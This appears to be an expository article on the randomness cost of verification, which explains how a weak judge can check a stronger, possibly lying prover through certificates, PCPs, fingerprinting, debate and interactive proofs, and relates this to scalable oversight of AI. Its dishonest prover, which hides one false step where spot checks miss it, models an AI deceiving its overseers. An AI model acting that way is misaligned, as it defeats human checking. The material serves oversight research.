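# How many random bits a weak judge needs to check a stronger AI system

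## What a weak judge is and what a coin does for it

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a person or a weaker model can check the output of a more capable AI system. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a closely related problem, in which a party with little time or memory must decide whether a claim is true, with help only from a much stronger party that may lie. They found that it helps the weak party a great deal to toss coins that the strong party cannot predict. Coins are a resource, like time and memory, so one can ask how many a given check needs.

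*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical case in which a language model reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs one bit, yes or no, for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could check those bits by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for a single training label.

In a simpler case, an AI system hands a judge a log of one million steps and claims that the result on the last line is right. Each step follows from a few earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the judge can check any one step without reading the rest. The judge can open the log anywhere but has time for only a few steps, memory for about as many, and no one to help. If the result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and there may be only one.

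### The parties and what they owe each other

The weak party is called the *verifier*, or the *judge* in work on AI oversight. The strong party that argues for the claim is the *prover*. Goldreich (2007) observes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof, so the theory assumes a prover that will send whatever gets the claim accepted. The theory also puts no limit on the prover's computing power. Some procedures, called *debates*, add a second strong party, the *refuter*, which argues that the claim is false.

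A *certificate* is written evidence for a claim, which the prover fixes before the verifier tosses any coin. The million-step log is a certificate only if the AI system has handed over all of it and cannot change it afterwards. If the system instead keeps the log and reads out steps on request, it can make up each answer to suit the questions so far. Guan and colleagues design their procedure to prevent this.

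A working procedure must be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. The probability is over the verifier's coins alone. In Goldreich's definition, the verifier always accepts a true claim, given a suitable prover, and rejects a false one at least half the time. Arora and Barak's draft textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) uses an acceptance probability of at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones.

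The exact thresholds matter little, because the verifier can repeat the procedure. If it accepts a false claim with probability 1/2 in one run, it accepts the claim in all of *k* runs with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, provided it tosses fresh coins each time. For ten runs that is 1 in 1,024, but ten runs also need ten times as many coins. A verifier's *coin budget* is the largest number of coins it tosses on any input of a given length, including those tossed in repeated runs.

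### Why an unpredictable choice helps, and how little

Suppose a judge always reads steps 1, 500,000 and 1,000,000. A prover that knows this rule can write one false line at step 700,000 and compute everything after it correctly from the false value, and all three steps will pass. Any other fixed rule fails in the same way, including a fixed rule for asking questions. A prover can work out in advance what a judge without coins will ask, as Goldreich explains, so it can send all its answers at once. Conversation with such a judge therefore achieves no more than a written certificate.

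A *coin*, or *random bit*, is one fair, independent yes-or-no choice. Twenty coins have 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible outcomes, just enough to give each of the million steps in the log at least one, but the outcomes do not divide evenly among the steps. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) reads the tosses as a number, divides by the number of options and keeps the remainder. Every option then gets at least half its fair share. In the log, 48,576 steps get two outcomes each and the other 951,424 get one. A prover that knows this method puts its error in a step with only one outcome, which the judge checks with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

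With 20 coins, the judge catches this prover about once in a million tries, whereas without them it never does. Repeating the pick helps little, since a thousand picks use 20,000 coins and still find the bad step only about once in a thousand tries. For an even chance, the judge needs more than 700,000 picks and about 14.5 million coins. It would then do better to read the whole log, which takes no coins.

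It can also matter who sees the coins. Coins are *private* if the other parties never see them, and *public* if the other parties see each one when the verifier tosses it, but not before. Either kind works for checking the log, because a prover that learns which step was chosen after handing over the log can no longer change it.

In other tests, the judge must keep the coin flips secret. In an example from Arora and Barak, Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. She turns her back while Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups and flips a coin to choose which goes on the left. Then she tastes both and names them. If she cannot taste the difference, she is right half the time, and her chance of passing 50 rounds is 1/2<sup>50</sup>, less than one in a quadrillion. If she could see Arthur's coin, she would pass every round without tasting anything.

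### Four ways to make a few coins enough

Spot checks work worst when only one step is bad, and better when a false result needs many bad steps. If at least 1 percent of the steps must be wrong, 300 random picks hit one of them about 95 percent of the time, for 6,000 coins. A log of a billion steps would need the same 300 picks, at 30 coins each instead of 20. Guan and colleagues rely on this effect for computations they call *robust*, in which the output stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers from an outside source change. A false output then requires more than that fraction of false answers, and a modest sample will probably include one. Many computations are not robust, such as a long addition, where one wrong carry is enough to make the total wrong.

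The judge can still force the prover to spread the error by requiring a specially encoded log. In such a log, a false claim leaves faults in so much of the text that a few random checks find one.

Another judge may have time to read the whole log but little memory. The verifier in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) is like this, and it must read in order. The computation it checks moves several reading heads (pointers to positions in the input), but the verifier can follow only one, which it chooses by flipping coins. Choosing among eight heads takes three coins, even if the log grows to a billion steps, because the number of heads depends on the problem and not on the length of the input. A prover that lies about one head, without knowing which one the verifier follows, has a one in eight chance of being caught. The coins have to be private, because a prover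 that saw them could lie about a head the verifier wasn't following.

The remaining possibility is that someone points out the error. Suppose a refuter names step 700,000 in the log. The judge reads that step, sees that it does not follow, and rejects the claim without tossing a coin. A dishonest refuter can do little harm by naming a correct step, since the judge will check it and find nothing wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to debates for AI oversight. One debater writes out a computation, the other names a location, and the judge checks only there.

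The weakness of this remedy is that it needs a refuter that is both honest and able to find the error. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the AI models can be trusted. This objection is serious, but it does not apply to the single-prover forms of the other three remedies.

### Coins, queries and other costs

Papers on this subject count different things, and a small number in one column can hide a large one in another.

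- Coins: the random bits that the verifier tosses.
- Queries: the bits that the verifier reads from the evidence, from the input or from an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions and stands for human judgment or a database. One step of a log may be many bits long, so one look at it can cost many queries.
- Memory: how much the verifier can keep at one time. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (2011) limits it separately from the random bits.
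- Time: how many elementary operations the verifier performs. A verifier with very little memory may not notice that it is going round in circles, so Gezer distinguishes *weak error*, which counts only false acceptance, from *strong error*, which also counts a verifier tricked into running forever.
- Length of evidence: everything the strong parties write, whether or not the verifier reads it.

A judge helped by a refuter tosses no coins and reads only one step and its address of about 20 bits, but someone still has to write a million steps and someone has to search them. The verifier that follows one head out of eight tosses three coins per pass and reads everything. Because human time is usually among the most expensive resources, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads, though the debate transcript may be far longer.

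### How a cost grows

Any single log needs some definite number of coins. It is more informative to know how that number changes as the log's length, *n*, increases.

| Growth | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 | *n* = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (for example 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Logarithmic (log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Polynomial (*n*) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
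| Polynomial (*n*<sup>2</sup>) | 1 million | 1 trillion | 1 quintillion |

If the number of coins grows as log<sub>2</sub> *n*, doubling the input length *n* adds one coin. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of *n*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, complexity theorists treat a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time and infeasible if it takes exponential time. Exponential growth is far faster, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> already has 302 digits when *n* is 1,000. These labels ignore constant factors, so 5 log<sub>2</sub> *n* is still logarithmic. A constant number of coins can also be large, as with a verifier that tosses a million coins on every input, whatever its length.

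Any computer can easily toss 30 coins instead of 20, but the growth matters because the number of coins limits how many places in the log the judge might read. A verifier with ten coins has at most 1,024 different courses of action on a given log. If each of them opens the log at one place, at least 998,976 of the million steps are never read, and the prover can work out which. A judge that reads only a few places therefore needs more coins as the log gets longer, if the log is plain and has a single bad step. This argument doesn't apply to a judge that reads everything or has a refuter to direct it.

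### Four kinds of claim

The kind of claim matters too. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them as the input grows.

- NL holds the problems solvable with logarithmic memory and guessing. Example: can a reader get from one web page to another by following links? A lucky guesser only has to remember the current page and the number of clicks so far.
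- P holds the problems solvable in polynomial time. Example: do two given whole numbers have no common divisor greater than 1? Euclid's algorithm answers this with a short series of divisions.
- NP holds the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Example: does a social network contain a group of a given size, say 300 people, who are all friends with each other?
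- PSPACE holds the problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Example: does the first player have a winning strategy in a board game that lasts at most polynomially many moves? UMass' *Lecture 14* gives the method, a search through the tree of possible games.

The example of the 300 friends comes from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post about the P versus NP problem. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a list than trying every group of 300.

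*Lecture 7* (Beame, 2016) explains that each class contains the one before it. As of December 2026, it was still not known whether NP is larger than P. Checking the million-step log is a problem in P, since a judge with enough time could redo the work. A claim about a board game is harder to support in writing, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every line of play, and the full list of replies is usually far too long to hand over, let alone read.

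How many coins does a weak judge need to check each kind of claim? Must the number grow with the length of the evidence, or is one fixed number enough for logs of any length? For claims that need more coins as the evidence grows when there is a single prover, can a debate avoid that increase?

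## Checking a written certificate with logarithmically many coins, 1989 to 2026

Counting coins is simplest when one prover writes a certificate, nobody argues against it, and the verifier tosses its coins only after the text is final. For claims in NP, a number of coins proportional to log *n* is then enough, whether the verifier reads only a few places in the certificate or reads all of it in order but can remember very little.

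### How far a few coins reach

Suppose the verifier tosses *r* coins and makes *q* queries to the certificate. Suppose also that the queries are *non-adaptive*, which means that the coins and the input settle all *q* positions before the verifier reads any of them. The tosses have 2<sup>*r*</sup> possible outcomes, and each leads to at most *q* positions, so the verifier can reach at most *q* × 2<sup>*r*</sup> positions in all. If the certificate has *L* positions and its only fault could be in any one of them, then *q* × 2<sup>*r*</sup> must be at least *L*. In terms of coins:

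*r* ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*q*)

For a certificate with a million positions, this *coverage bound* gives 20 coins for one query, 17 for ten queries and 10 for a thousand. A verifier that chooses each position after seeing the earlier answers may cover more of the certificate, because with *q* yes-or-no answers there are up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1 positions it could read for each outcome of the coins. For a fixed *q*, the number of coins still has to grow with log *L*.

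A verifier with enough coins to reach every position may still have a poor chance of finding the fault, as with the spot checks of the million-step log. If it reads *q* of the certificate's *L* positions, there is at least one position that it reads with probability at most *q*/*L*. A prover can put its only error there, so to catch that error with probability one half, the verifier must read at least half the certificate, however many coins it tosses.

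### Coins in place of memory

The coverage bound does not apply to a verifier that reads the whole certificate in order, since it misses nothing, but such a verifier is limited by its memory. The satisfiability problem, which is as hard as any problem in NP, is to decide whether a long list of conditions on yes-or-no unknowns can all hold together. One condition might be "unknown 17 is yes or unknown 40,212 is no". A certificate gives a value for every unknown. A verifier that can go back and forth in the certificate checks each condition by looking up the values it mentions, which takes no coins and only enough memory for a few positions. With so little memory, a verifier that reads the certificate only once, from start to finish, no longer has the value of unknown 17 in memory when it needs it.

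The prover can help by writing out the full list of values again for each condition. As the verifier reads the fifth copy, it uses the relevant values to check the fifth condition. But a dishonest prover will change the values from copy to copy to suit each condition. The verifier must therefore check that all the copies are the same, and each may be a million bits long.

*Fingerprinting* does this with a few coins. The verifier treats the bits of a copy as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. To keep the numbers small, it divides the result by a fixed prime and stores only the remainder. For example, the copies 1011 and 1101 become *x*<sup>3</sup> + *x* + 1 and *x*<sup>3</sup> + *x*<sup>2</sup> + 1. At *x* = 5 these polynomials equal 131 and 151, which leave remainders 1 and 8 when divided by the prime 13, so the copies differ. The difference between the polynomials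 is *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x*, which is zero only at 0 and 1, so 11 of the 13 possible points reveal that the copies differ.

The verifier can compute a fingerprint as it reads the bits. For each new bit, it multiplies the running value by *x*, adds the bit and takes the remainder. For 1011 at *x* = 5, the running values are 1, 5, 0 and 1.

Two different polynomials with *L* coefficients agree at no more than *L* − 1 points. For copies of a million bits, the verifier can compute modulo a prime slightly above 2<sup>27</sup> = 134,217,728 and toss 27 coins to choose a point between 0 and 2<sup>27</sup> − 1. Different copies have the same fingerprint at no more than 999,999 of those points, so the verifier misses the difference with probability below 0.75 percent. It stores three 28-bit numbers (the point, the fingerprint of the first copy and the running value for the current copy) and a few counters.

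The same 27 coins work for every copy. If the conditions cannot all hold together but each copy satisfies its own condition, at least one copy must differ from the first. The fingerprint detects the difference more than 99 percent of the time. For copies of a billion bits, keeping the same error probability takes 37 coins.

The prover must not learn the point before it writes the certificate. At *x* = 1, for example, the fingerprint is the number of ones in the copy, so a prover that knew this point in advance could rearrange the bits without changing the fingerprint.

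Without coins, a verifier that compares two copies of a text in a single reading needs as many bits of memory as a copy has, *L*. With less, two different texts would leave it in the same state after the first copy, and it could not tell them apart. Coins reduce the memory needed, but only up to a limit. A verifier with *s* bits of memory and *r* coins can store at most *s* × 2<sup>*r*</sup> bits in total across all possible coin outcomes. If that total is below *L*, some two texts leave it in the same state under every outcome, and it will accept one in place of the other. So *r* must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*s*), which is 13 coins for a million-bit text and 150 bits of memory. For this task, the number of coins has to grow with the length of the text unless the memory grows nearly as fast as the text.

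Anne Condon and Richard Ladner proved in 1995 that verifiers with logarithmic memory and logarithmically many coins can check exactly the claims in NP. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* presents this result alongside related ones, which make up the first three rows below. In every row, the verifier has logarithmic memory and runs in polynomial time, and there is no refuter.

| How the verifier reads the certificate | Coins | Claims it can check |
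|---|---|---|
| Once, in order | None | NL |
| Once, in order | Order log *n* | NP |
| Once, in order | Polynomially many | NP |
| Back and forth | None | NP |

Coins thus make up for the verifier's inability to re-read the certificate, but using more than order log *n* of them does not let it check any additional claims. This is because a verifier with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many *configurations*, meaning combinations of memory contents and reading positions. Given the certificate, a polynomial-time machine can list them all, track their probabilities step by step, and so compute the verifier's exact chance of accepting. This machine can check without coins any claim that the low-memory verifier can check with them, so every such claim is in NP. With a fixed number of coins, the low-memory verifier can check only the claims in NL.

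### Certificates that need only a few reads

By the *probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem*, each claim in NP has a certificate that spreads every error so widely that a verifier can check it with order log *n* coins and a constant number of queries. Two papers from the 1990s established the theorem, one by Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra and the other by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy.

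A simple code shows how an encoding can spread an error. For a message of three bits, the encoding records whether each of the eight subsets of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit of the message changes four of the eight entries. For messages of any length, the encodings of two different messages differ in exactly half their positions, so comparing them at one random position tells them apart half the time. The drawback is that the encoding of an *n*-bit message has 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, so choosing one at random takes *n* coins.

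Encoding the message with a polynomial spreads errors almost as well and takes far less space. The prover treats the message as part of the table of values of a low-degree polynomial in several variables, and writes out the whole table. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of the points, which is also why fingerprinting works. With suitable parameters, the table's length is polynomial in *n*, so order log *n* coins are enough to choose a random point in it.

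A dishonest prover might not write a genuine table, so the verifier must test for this too. It picks a random line through the table and checks that the values along the line fit a low-degree polynomial in one variable. A table that passes on nearly all lines must be close to a genuine one. To check that the encoded message satisfies the original conditions, the verifier combines them into algebraic identities and tests those at random points. These tests still read more than a constant number of bits, and the proof of the theorem reduces this number by encoding the tests themselves in the same way.

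In 2007, Irit Dinur published a different proof, which uses *gap amplification*. It starts with a list of conditions in which perhaps only one in a million fails. Each round replaces the list with a longer one in which the failing fraction is about twice as large, until that fraction reaches a fixed level. About 20 rounds are enough, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. The verifier then picks one condition at random and reads the few values it involves. Each round lengthens the list by a constant factor, so it adds a constant number of coins to the final choice. If the factor were 1,000, the choice would take about 220 coins instead of 20. For a list of *m* conditions, the number of rounds is about log<sub>2</sub> *m*, so the number of coins still grows only as log *m*.

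Arora and Safra also showed that, unless P equals NP, no verifier can check every claim in NP if its numbers of coins and queries both grow more slowly than log *n*. The proof repeatedly reduces the question to a smaller one. For a claim about an input of *n* bits, it builds a graph with one node for each pair of a coin outcome and a set of answers that would make the verifier accept. With *r* coins and *q* queries, there are at most 2<sup>*r*+*q*</sup> such pairs. An edge joins two nodes if they have different coin outcomes and their answers agree at every position they share. If the claim is true, some certificate passes under every coin outcome, so the graph contains a group of 2<sup>*r*</sup> nodes that are all joined to each other. If the claim is false, no such group exists.

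Asking whether the group exists is like asking whether a social network contains 300 mutual friends, so it is also a question in NP, but a smaller one. If *r* + *q* is a quarter of log<sub>2</sub> *n*, the graph has *n*<sup>1/4</sup> nodes and takes about √*n* bits to describe. One round reduces a million-bit question to a thousand bits, and the next reduces it to about 30, which a computer can settle by trying every possibility. Each round takes polynomial time, and so does the whole procedure. The limit holds only if both *r* and *q* are small, since a verifier that reads the entire certificate needs no coins.

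In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported that the model's algorithm solves satisfiability with three unknowns per condition in time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). That is far from polynomial, so Arora and Safra's limit still holds.

The length of the certificate also matters, because the prover has to write it. For a claim whose certificate takes *T* steps to check in the ordinary way, the shortest known certificates that can be checked with a constant number of queries have *near-linear* length, meaning *T* times a fixed power of log *T*. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (Park and Fan, 2026) achieves this length and also guarantees that anyone who reads at most *b* bits of the certificate learns only that the claim is true. The verifier tosses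 on the order of log(*T* + *b*) coins, always accepts a correct certificate, and accepts a false claim at most half the time. By the coverage bound, checking a text of that length with a constant number of queries requires at least order log *T* coins, so only the constant factor could be improved.

The number of queries in Park and Fan's construction does not depend on *T*, but with the constants in Dinur's analysis it is at least ten trillion. A judge with a log of a million steps would do far better to read the whole log.

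### The price of more confidence

A verifier that accepts false claims half the time has to repeat its check. If each run uses *r* coins, *k* independent runs reduce the error to 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> and use *kr* coins in total. At 30 coins per run, reducing the error below one in a million takes 20 runs and 600 coins.

Russell Impagliazzo and David Zuckerman showed in *How to Recycle Random Bits* (1989) that the runs need not be independent. One way to use fewer coins is to take a random walk on an *expander graph*, a network in which each node has only a few neighbours but the walk's position soon becomes almost independent of where it began. The graph has one node for each of the 2<sup>*r*</sup> possible coin strings. The verifier tosses *r* coins to choose a starting node, then repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. At each node it runs the check once, using that node's string as its coins.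 Each step uses log<sub>2</sub> *d* coins if each node has *d* neighbours, so *k* steps bring the total to *r* + O(*k*), where O(*k*) means at most a constant times *k*.

For a false claim and a given certificate, call a string bad if it makes the verifier accept. The prover succeeds only if every node on the walk is bad. Let β be the fraction of bad nodes, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the walk mixes (the second-largest eigenvalue of the graph's transition matrix, in absolute value). Then the chance that a walk of *k* steps meets only bad nodes is at most

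β × (β + λ(1 − β))<sup>*k*</sup>

With 64 neighbours per node, λ can be about 1/4. If half the strings are bad, each step multiplies the bound by 5/8, and 28 steps bring it below one in a million. At 6 coins per step, the total is 30 + 168 = 198 coins instead of 600. The verifier makes 29 runs instead of 20, and each run needs access to the certificate. A verifier that reads the certificate only once has to do all the runs at the same time, which takes about 29 times the memory of one run.

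In 1995, Ran Canetti, Guy Even and Oded Goldreich proved that no *sampler* can eliminate nearly all the extra coins. A sampler is a procedure that estimates the average of 2<sup>*r*</sup> values by looking at *q* of them. If the estimate may be wrong with probability at most δ, a sampler needs at least about *r* − log<sub>2</sub> *q* + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) coins.

The argument for repeated checks is similar to the one behind the coverage bound. Suppose a procedure tosses *R* coins to choose *q* strings for an *r*-coin check. We pick slightly more than a fraction δ of its 2<sup>*R*</sup> outcomes and declare all the strings they lead to bad. If at most half of all strings are now bad, the procedure fails with probability greater than δ on a check with exactly these bad strings. To avoid that, *q* × δ × 2<sup>*R*</sup> has to be at least about 2<sup>*r*−1</sup>. For 29 runs of a 30-coin check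 and an error of one in a million, the minimum is 45 coins. The expander walk uses between four and five times as many. The bound applies to methods that must work for every check, so a method designed for one particular check might use fewer coins.

### Stretching a short seed

Some low-memory verifiers toss a new coin at almost every step, so a single run uses polynomially many tosses. A *pseudorandom generator* can reduce this number without changing the check or the certificate. It stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a long string that the verifier uses as its coin tosses.

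This works because the verifier has so little memory. Hoza (2022), in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, compares a low-memory machine to someone with a single coin, who can see the latest toss but has to write down any earlier toss they want to use again. Once the input and the certificate are fixed, only the coins vary, and the verifier's possible runs can be drawn as a layered diagram. Each layer has one node for every configuration the verifier could be in after a given number of tosses. Two arrows lead from each node to the next layer, one for heads and one for tails. Complexity theorists call this diagram a *read-once branching program*, and the number of nodes in a layer is its *width*. With logarithmic memory, the width is polynomial. The generator has to *fool* every program of this size, meaning that the stretched seed must lead to acceptance with nearly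 the same probability as real coins.

Every certificate gives such a program, whether the verifier reads the certificate once or many times. The prover gains nothing from knowing how the generator works, as long as it does not know the seed.

Noam Nisan constructed the best-known generator of this kind in 1992. For programs with *n* tosses, width *w* and error ε, its seed length is of order log(*wn*/ε) × log *n*. If *w* is polynomial in *n* and ε is fixed, the seed length is of order log<sup>2</sup> *n*.

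*A Forward–Backward Weight Analysis of INW for Permutation Branching Programs* (Cohen, Doron and Goldgraber, 2026) describes a related generator, which Impagliazzo, Nisan and Avi Wigderson published in 1994. The generator builds long outputs by doubling. It stretches a seed to produce the first half of the tosses, then moves one step on an expander graph to a neighbouring seed and stretches that one to produce the second half. The verifier carries only about log *w* bits from the first half to the second, which is too little to reveal that the two seeds are neighbours. Each doubling uses only the coins for one step on the graph. Twenty doublings are enough for a million tosses, so if a step took 100 coins, about 2,000 coins would replace the million.

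The seed, however, has on the order of log<sup>2</sup> *n* bits, which do not fit into logarithmic memory, and the generator reads the same parts of it repeatedly. The verifier therefore needs either more memory or a written record of its coins that it can re-read. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, proved that low-memory machines gain no power from being allowed to return to each coin a constant number of times. Their result does not cover stretching a seed, which requires far more re-readings.

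Much shorter seeds are possible in principle. Hoza gives the optimum as order log(*wn*/ε), and a counting argument shows that generators this good exist. For example, a single list of 2<sup>51</sup> random strings, about two quadrillion, would almost certainly fool every program with a million tosses and a million nodes per layer, with an error of at most 0.1. Choosing one string from the list takes 51 coins. The prover could have a copy of the list, since the same list works for every certificate.

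Nobody could store such a list, so a useful generator has to compute its strings from the seed with little memory. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody has found one whose seed grows more slowly than log<sup>2</sup> *n* even for programs of width four. They know of shorter seeds only for widths two and three and for restricted types of program. They improved the generator for one of those types, *permutation* programs. In these, no two nodes of a layer lead to the same node after the same toss, so one can trace a run backwards. The seed for these programs has length of order (log *w* + log(1/ε)) × log *n*, which is order log *n* when the width and the error are fixed.

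### The proof that L = BPL

L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve without coins. BPL is the class it can solve with coins in polynomial time and bounded probability of error. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the two are equal. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released that day, describes the result and its formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. The formal statement covers machines that toss fresh coins and halt in polynomial time whatever the tosses. Hoza's method, the best previous way to remove the coins, needed memory of order log<sup>3/2</sup> *n* / √(log log *n*).

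Most researchers had hoped to prove L = BPL with a generator whose seed has order log *n* bits. Such a seed has only polynomially many values, so a machine without coins could try them all and count how often the computation accepts. Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI's proof does not construct such a generator, and they call constructing one a fundamental open problem.

The proof works on the graph of configurations that the machine can reach on its input. Let *S* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one configuration to another, and let *e* list the immediate rewards, which are each configuration's chance of accepting on the next move. Since the graph has no cycles, the sum *I* + *S* + *S*<sup>2</sup> + … has finitely many nonzero terms. It equals (*I* − *S*)<sup>−1</sup>, and multiplying it by *e* gives the chance of acceptance from every configuration.

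A machine with logarithmic memory cannot do this calculation directly, because the tables are too large to store. Xie explains that the proof changes the graph in O(log *n*) stages. Each stage shifts some of the probability of moving on into the immediate rewards and splits heavily used configurations into copies, until all the remaining entries are small. The construction uses O(log *n*) random bits in total, so a machine without coins can try every possible value.

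Cohen and colleagues see a link to *weighted generators*, which attach a number to each seed and use a weighted average of the results. *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (Cheng and Wu, 2026) defines them formally and allows negative weights. A machine that goes through all the seeds can handle negative weights by subtracting, but a judge that tosses coins to pick one seed and runs its check once cannot use them. The judge could average over many random seeds, but if the weights can be as large as *W*, it may need on the order of *W*<sup>2</sup> runs for a reliable estimate.

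The effect of L = BPL on a judge checking a prover's certificate depends on whether the judge can re-read it. If the certificate is a stored file, the judge can treat it as part of the input. A low-memory check with coins is then an ordinary BPL computation, and by the new theorem the judge can replace it with a check that tosses no coins and needs only a constant factor more memory. Such a judge could already check every claim in NP without coins, given a certificate in a suitable format, so the gain is that the conversion now works for any existing check and the prover does not have to rewrite the certificate.

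If the judge sees the certificate only once, the theorem does not help. A machine that replaces coins with calculation has to follow the judge's behaviour under many different coin outcomes, and it needs to reread the certificate for each one. Pyne, Raz and Zhan make the same point in *Certified Hardness vs. Randomness for Log-Space* about a verifier that cannot simulate its prover. To try all its random bits, the verifier would need repeated access to the prover's output. A better simulation is unlikely to remove this obstacle. If judges with logarithmic memory could always do without coins while reading the certificate once, then by Condon and Ladner's theorem every problem in NP would be in NL. Since NL lies inside P, P would equal NP.

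A verifier that reads the certificate only once can still use far fewer coins than the computation it checks. Pyne and colleagues describe a method by Uma Girish, Ran Raz and Wei Zhan for checking any BPL computation, which may have tossed polynomially many coins. The prover writes out the probability that the computation is in each configuration after each step. The verifier reads these lists once, in order, and checks that each one follows from the one before. If the final probability is wrong, at least one list does not follow. The verifier uses only O(log *n*) coins and does not have to trust the prover's coins.

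For other checks of a certificate that is read only once, a pseudorandom generator is still the most general way to reduce the number of coin tosses, because it replaces only their source. Nisan's generator reduces any polynomial number of tosses to order log<sup>2</sup> *n*, but the judge needs memory to store the seed. An explicit generator with the optimal seed length would reduce the number to order log *n*, and the seed would fit into logarithmic memory. Both reductions require the certificate to be fixed in advance, because a prover that answers questions as they come can remember the whole conversation, and the diagram of possible runs may then be exponentially wide.

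## Talking to one prover or to two opponents, 1985 to 2011

A verifier has less control over a prover that answers questions as they come than over a written certificate, but it can also learn more from the prover. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, defined *interactive proofs*, in which a polynomial-time verifier tosses coins and exchanges messages with one prover. Such a verifier can check only the claims in NP with order log *n* coins, but it can check every claim in PSPACE with polynomially many. Adding a refuter reduces the number of coins needed for PSPACE to order log *n*.

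### Few coins and one prover

A verifier that tosses *r* coins has 2<sup>*r*</sup> possible coin strings. If *r* is 3 log<sub>2</sub> *n*, there are *n*<sup>3</sup> strings, few enough to list. So instead of talking to the verifier, the prover can write a certificate containing the whole conversation they would have for each coin string. A second verifier, which tosses no coins, reads the certificate, recomputes the first verifier's messages in each conversation, and accepts the claim if the first verifier accepts in at least two thirds of them.

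The second verifier also has to check that the conversations are consistent with each other. In a live conversation the prover sees only the verifier's messages, so whenever two conversations on the list contain the same verifier messages up to some point, the prover's replies up to that point must also be the same. Without this check, the prover could tailor its answers to coins it isn't supposed to see. A list that passes describes a strategy that a real prover could follow, so if the claim is false, at most a third of the conversations end in acceptance.

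Listing the conversation for every possible coin outcome turns any conversation with order log *n* coins into an ordinary NP certificate. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, calls so few coins useless, which is true for a verifier with time to read the whole list. The argument fails for larger numbers of coins because the list gets too long. For *n* = 1,000, 10 coins give 1,024 conversations and 30 coins give about a billion, but log<sup>2</sup> *n* coins, or about 100, give more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

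The same list explains why a single prover probably cannot support all PSPACE claims with few coins. If order log *n* coins were enough, NP would equal PSPACE. Even √*n* coins would give every such claim a certificate of about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> conversations, far shorter than the written strategies known for general board games.

### One round of sum-check

In 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by talking to one prover and tossing polynomially many coins. Such a verifier cannot check claims outside PSPACE, however many coins it tosses, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best chance any prover has of convincing it. The machine goes through the tree of all possible conversations, taking the best reply at each of the prover's turns and the average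 over each coin toss.

The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which checks a claim about how many ways there are to satisfy a list of conditions. Take three unknowns and the conditions "*x* or *y*" and "not *y*, or *z*". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the polynomial

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *y* + *yz*)

equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 when they do not. Its sum over the eight possible assignments is the number of assignments that satisfy both, which is 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 5, and that both parties calculate modulo the prime 257.

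The prover first sends a polynomial in one variable *X*, supposedly the sum of *g*(*X*, *y*, *z*) over the four choices of *y* and *z*. The true sum is 2*X* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would contradict the claim. The prover instead sends *X* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The verifier checks that addition and checks that the polynomial has degree at most 1, since *g* contains no higher power of *x*.

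The verifier then tosses eight coins to choose a number from 0 to 255. If it gets 10, the prover has to defend the claim that *g*(10, *y*, *z*) sums to 12 over the choices of *y* and *z*, when the true sum is 21. The polynomials *X* + 2 and 2*X* + 1 agree only at *X* = 1, so with probability 1/256 the prover gets a true claim to defend and its lie goes undetected. Otherwise it has to defend another false claim, about a sum with one fewer unknown.

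After three rounds and 24 coins, the remaining claim is about the value of *g* at one point, which the verifier computes for itself. In each round, the chance that a false claim turns into a true one is at most the degree of that round's polynomial divided by 256. The degrees here are 1, 2 and 1, so the verifier accepts the false count with probability at most 4/256, or 1 in 64. The coins can be public, as long as the prover sends each round's polynomial before it sees that round's coins.

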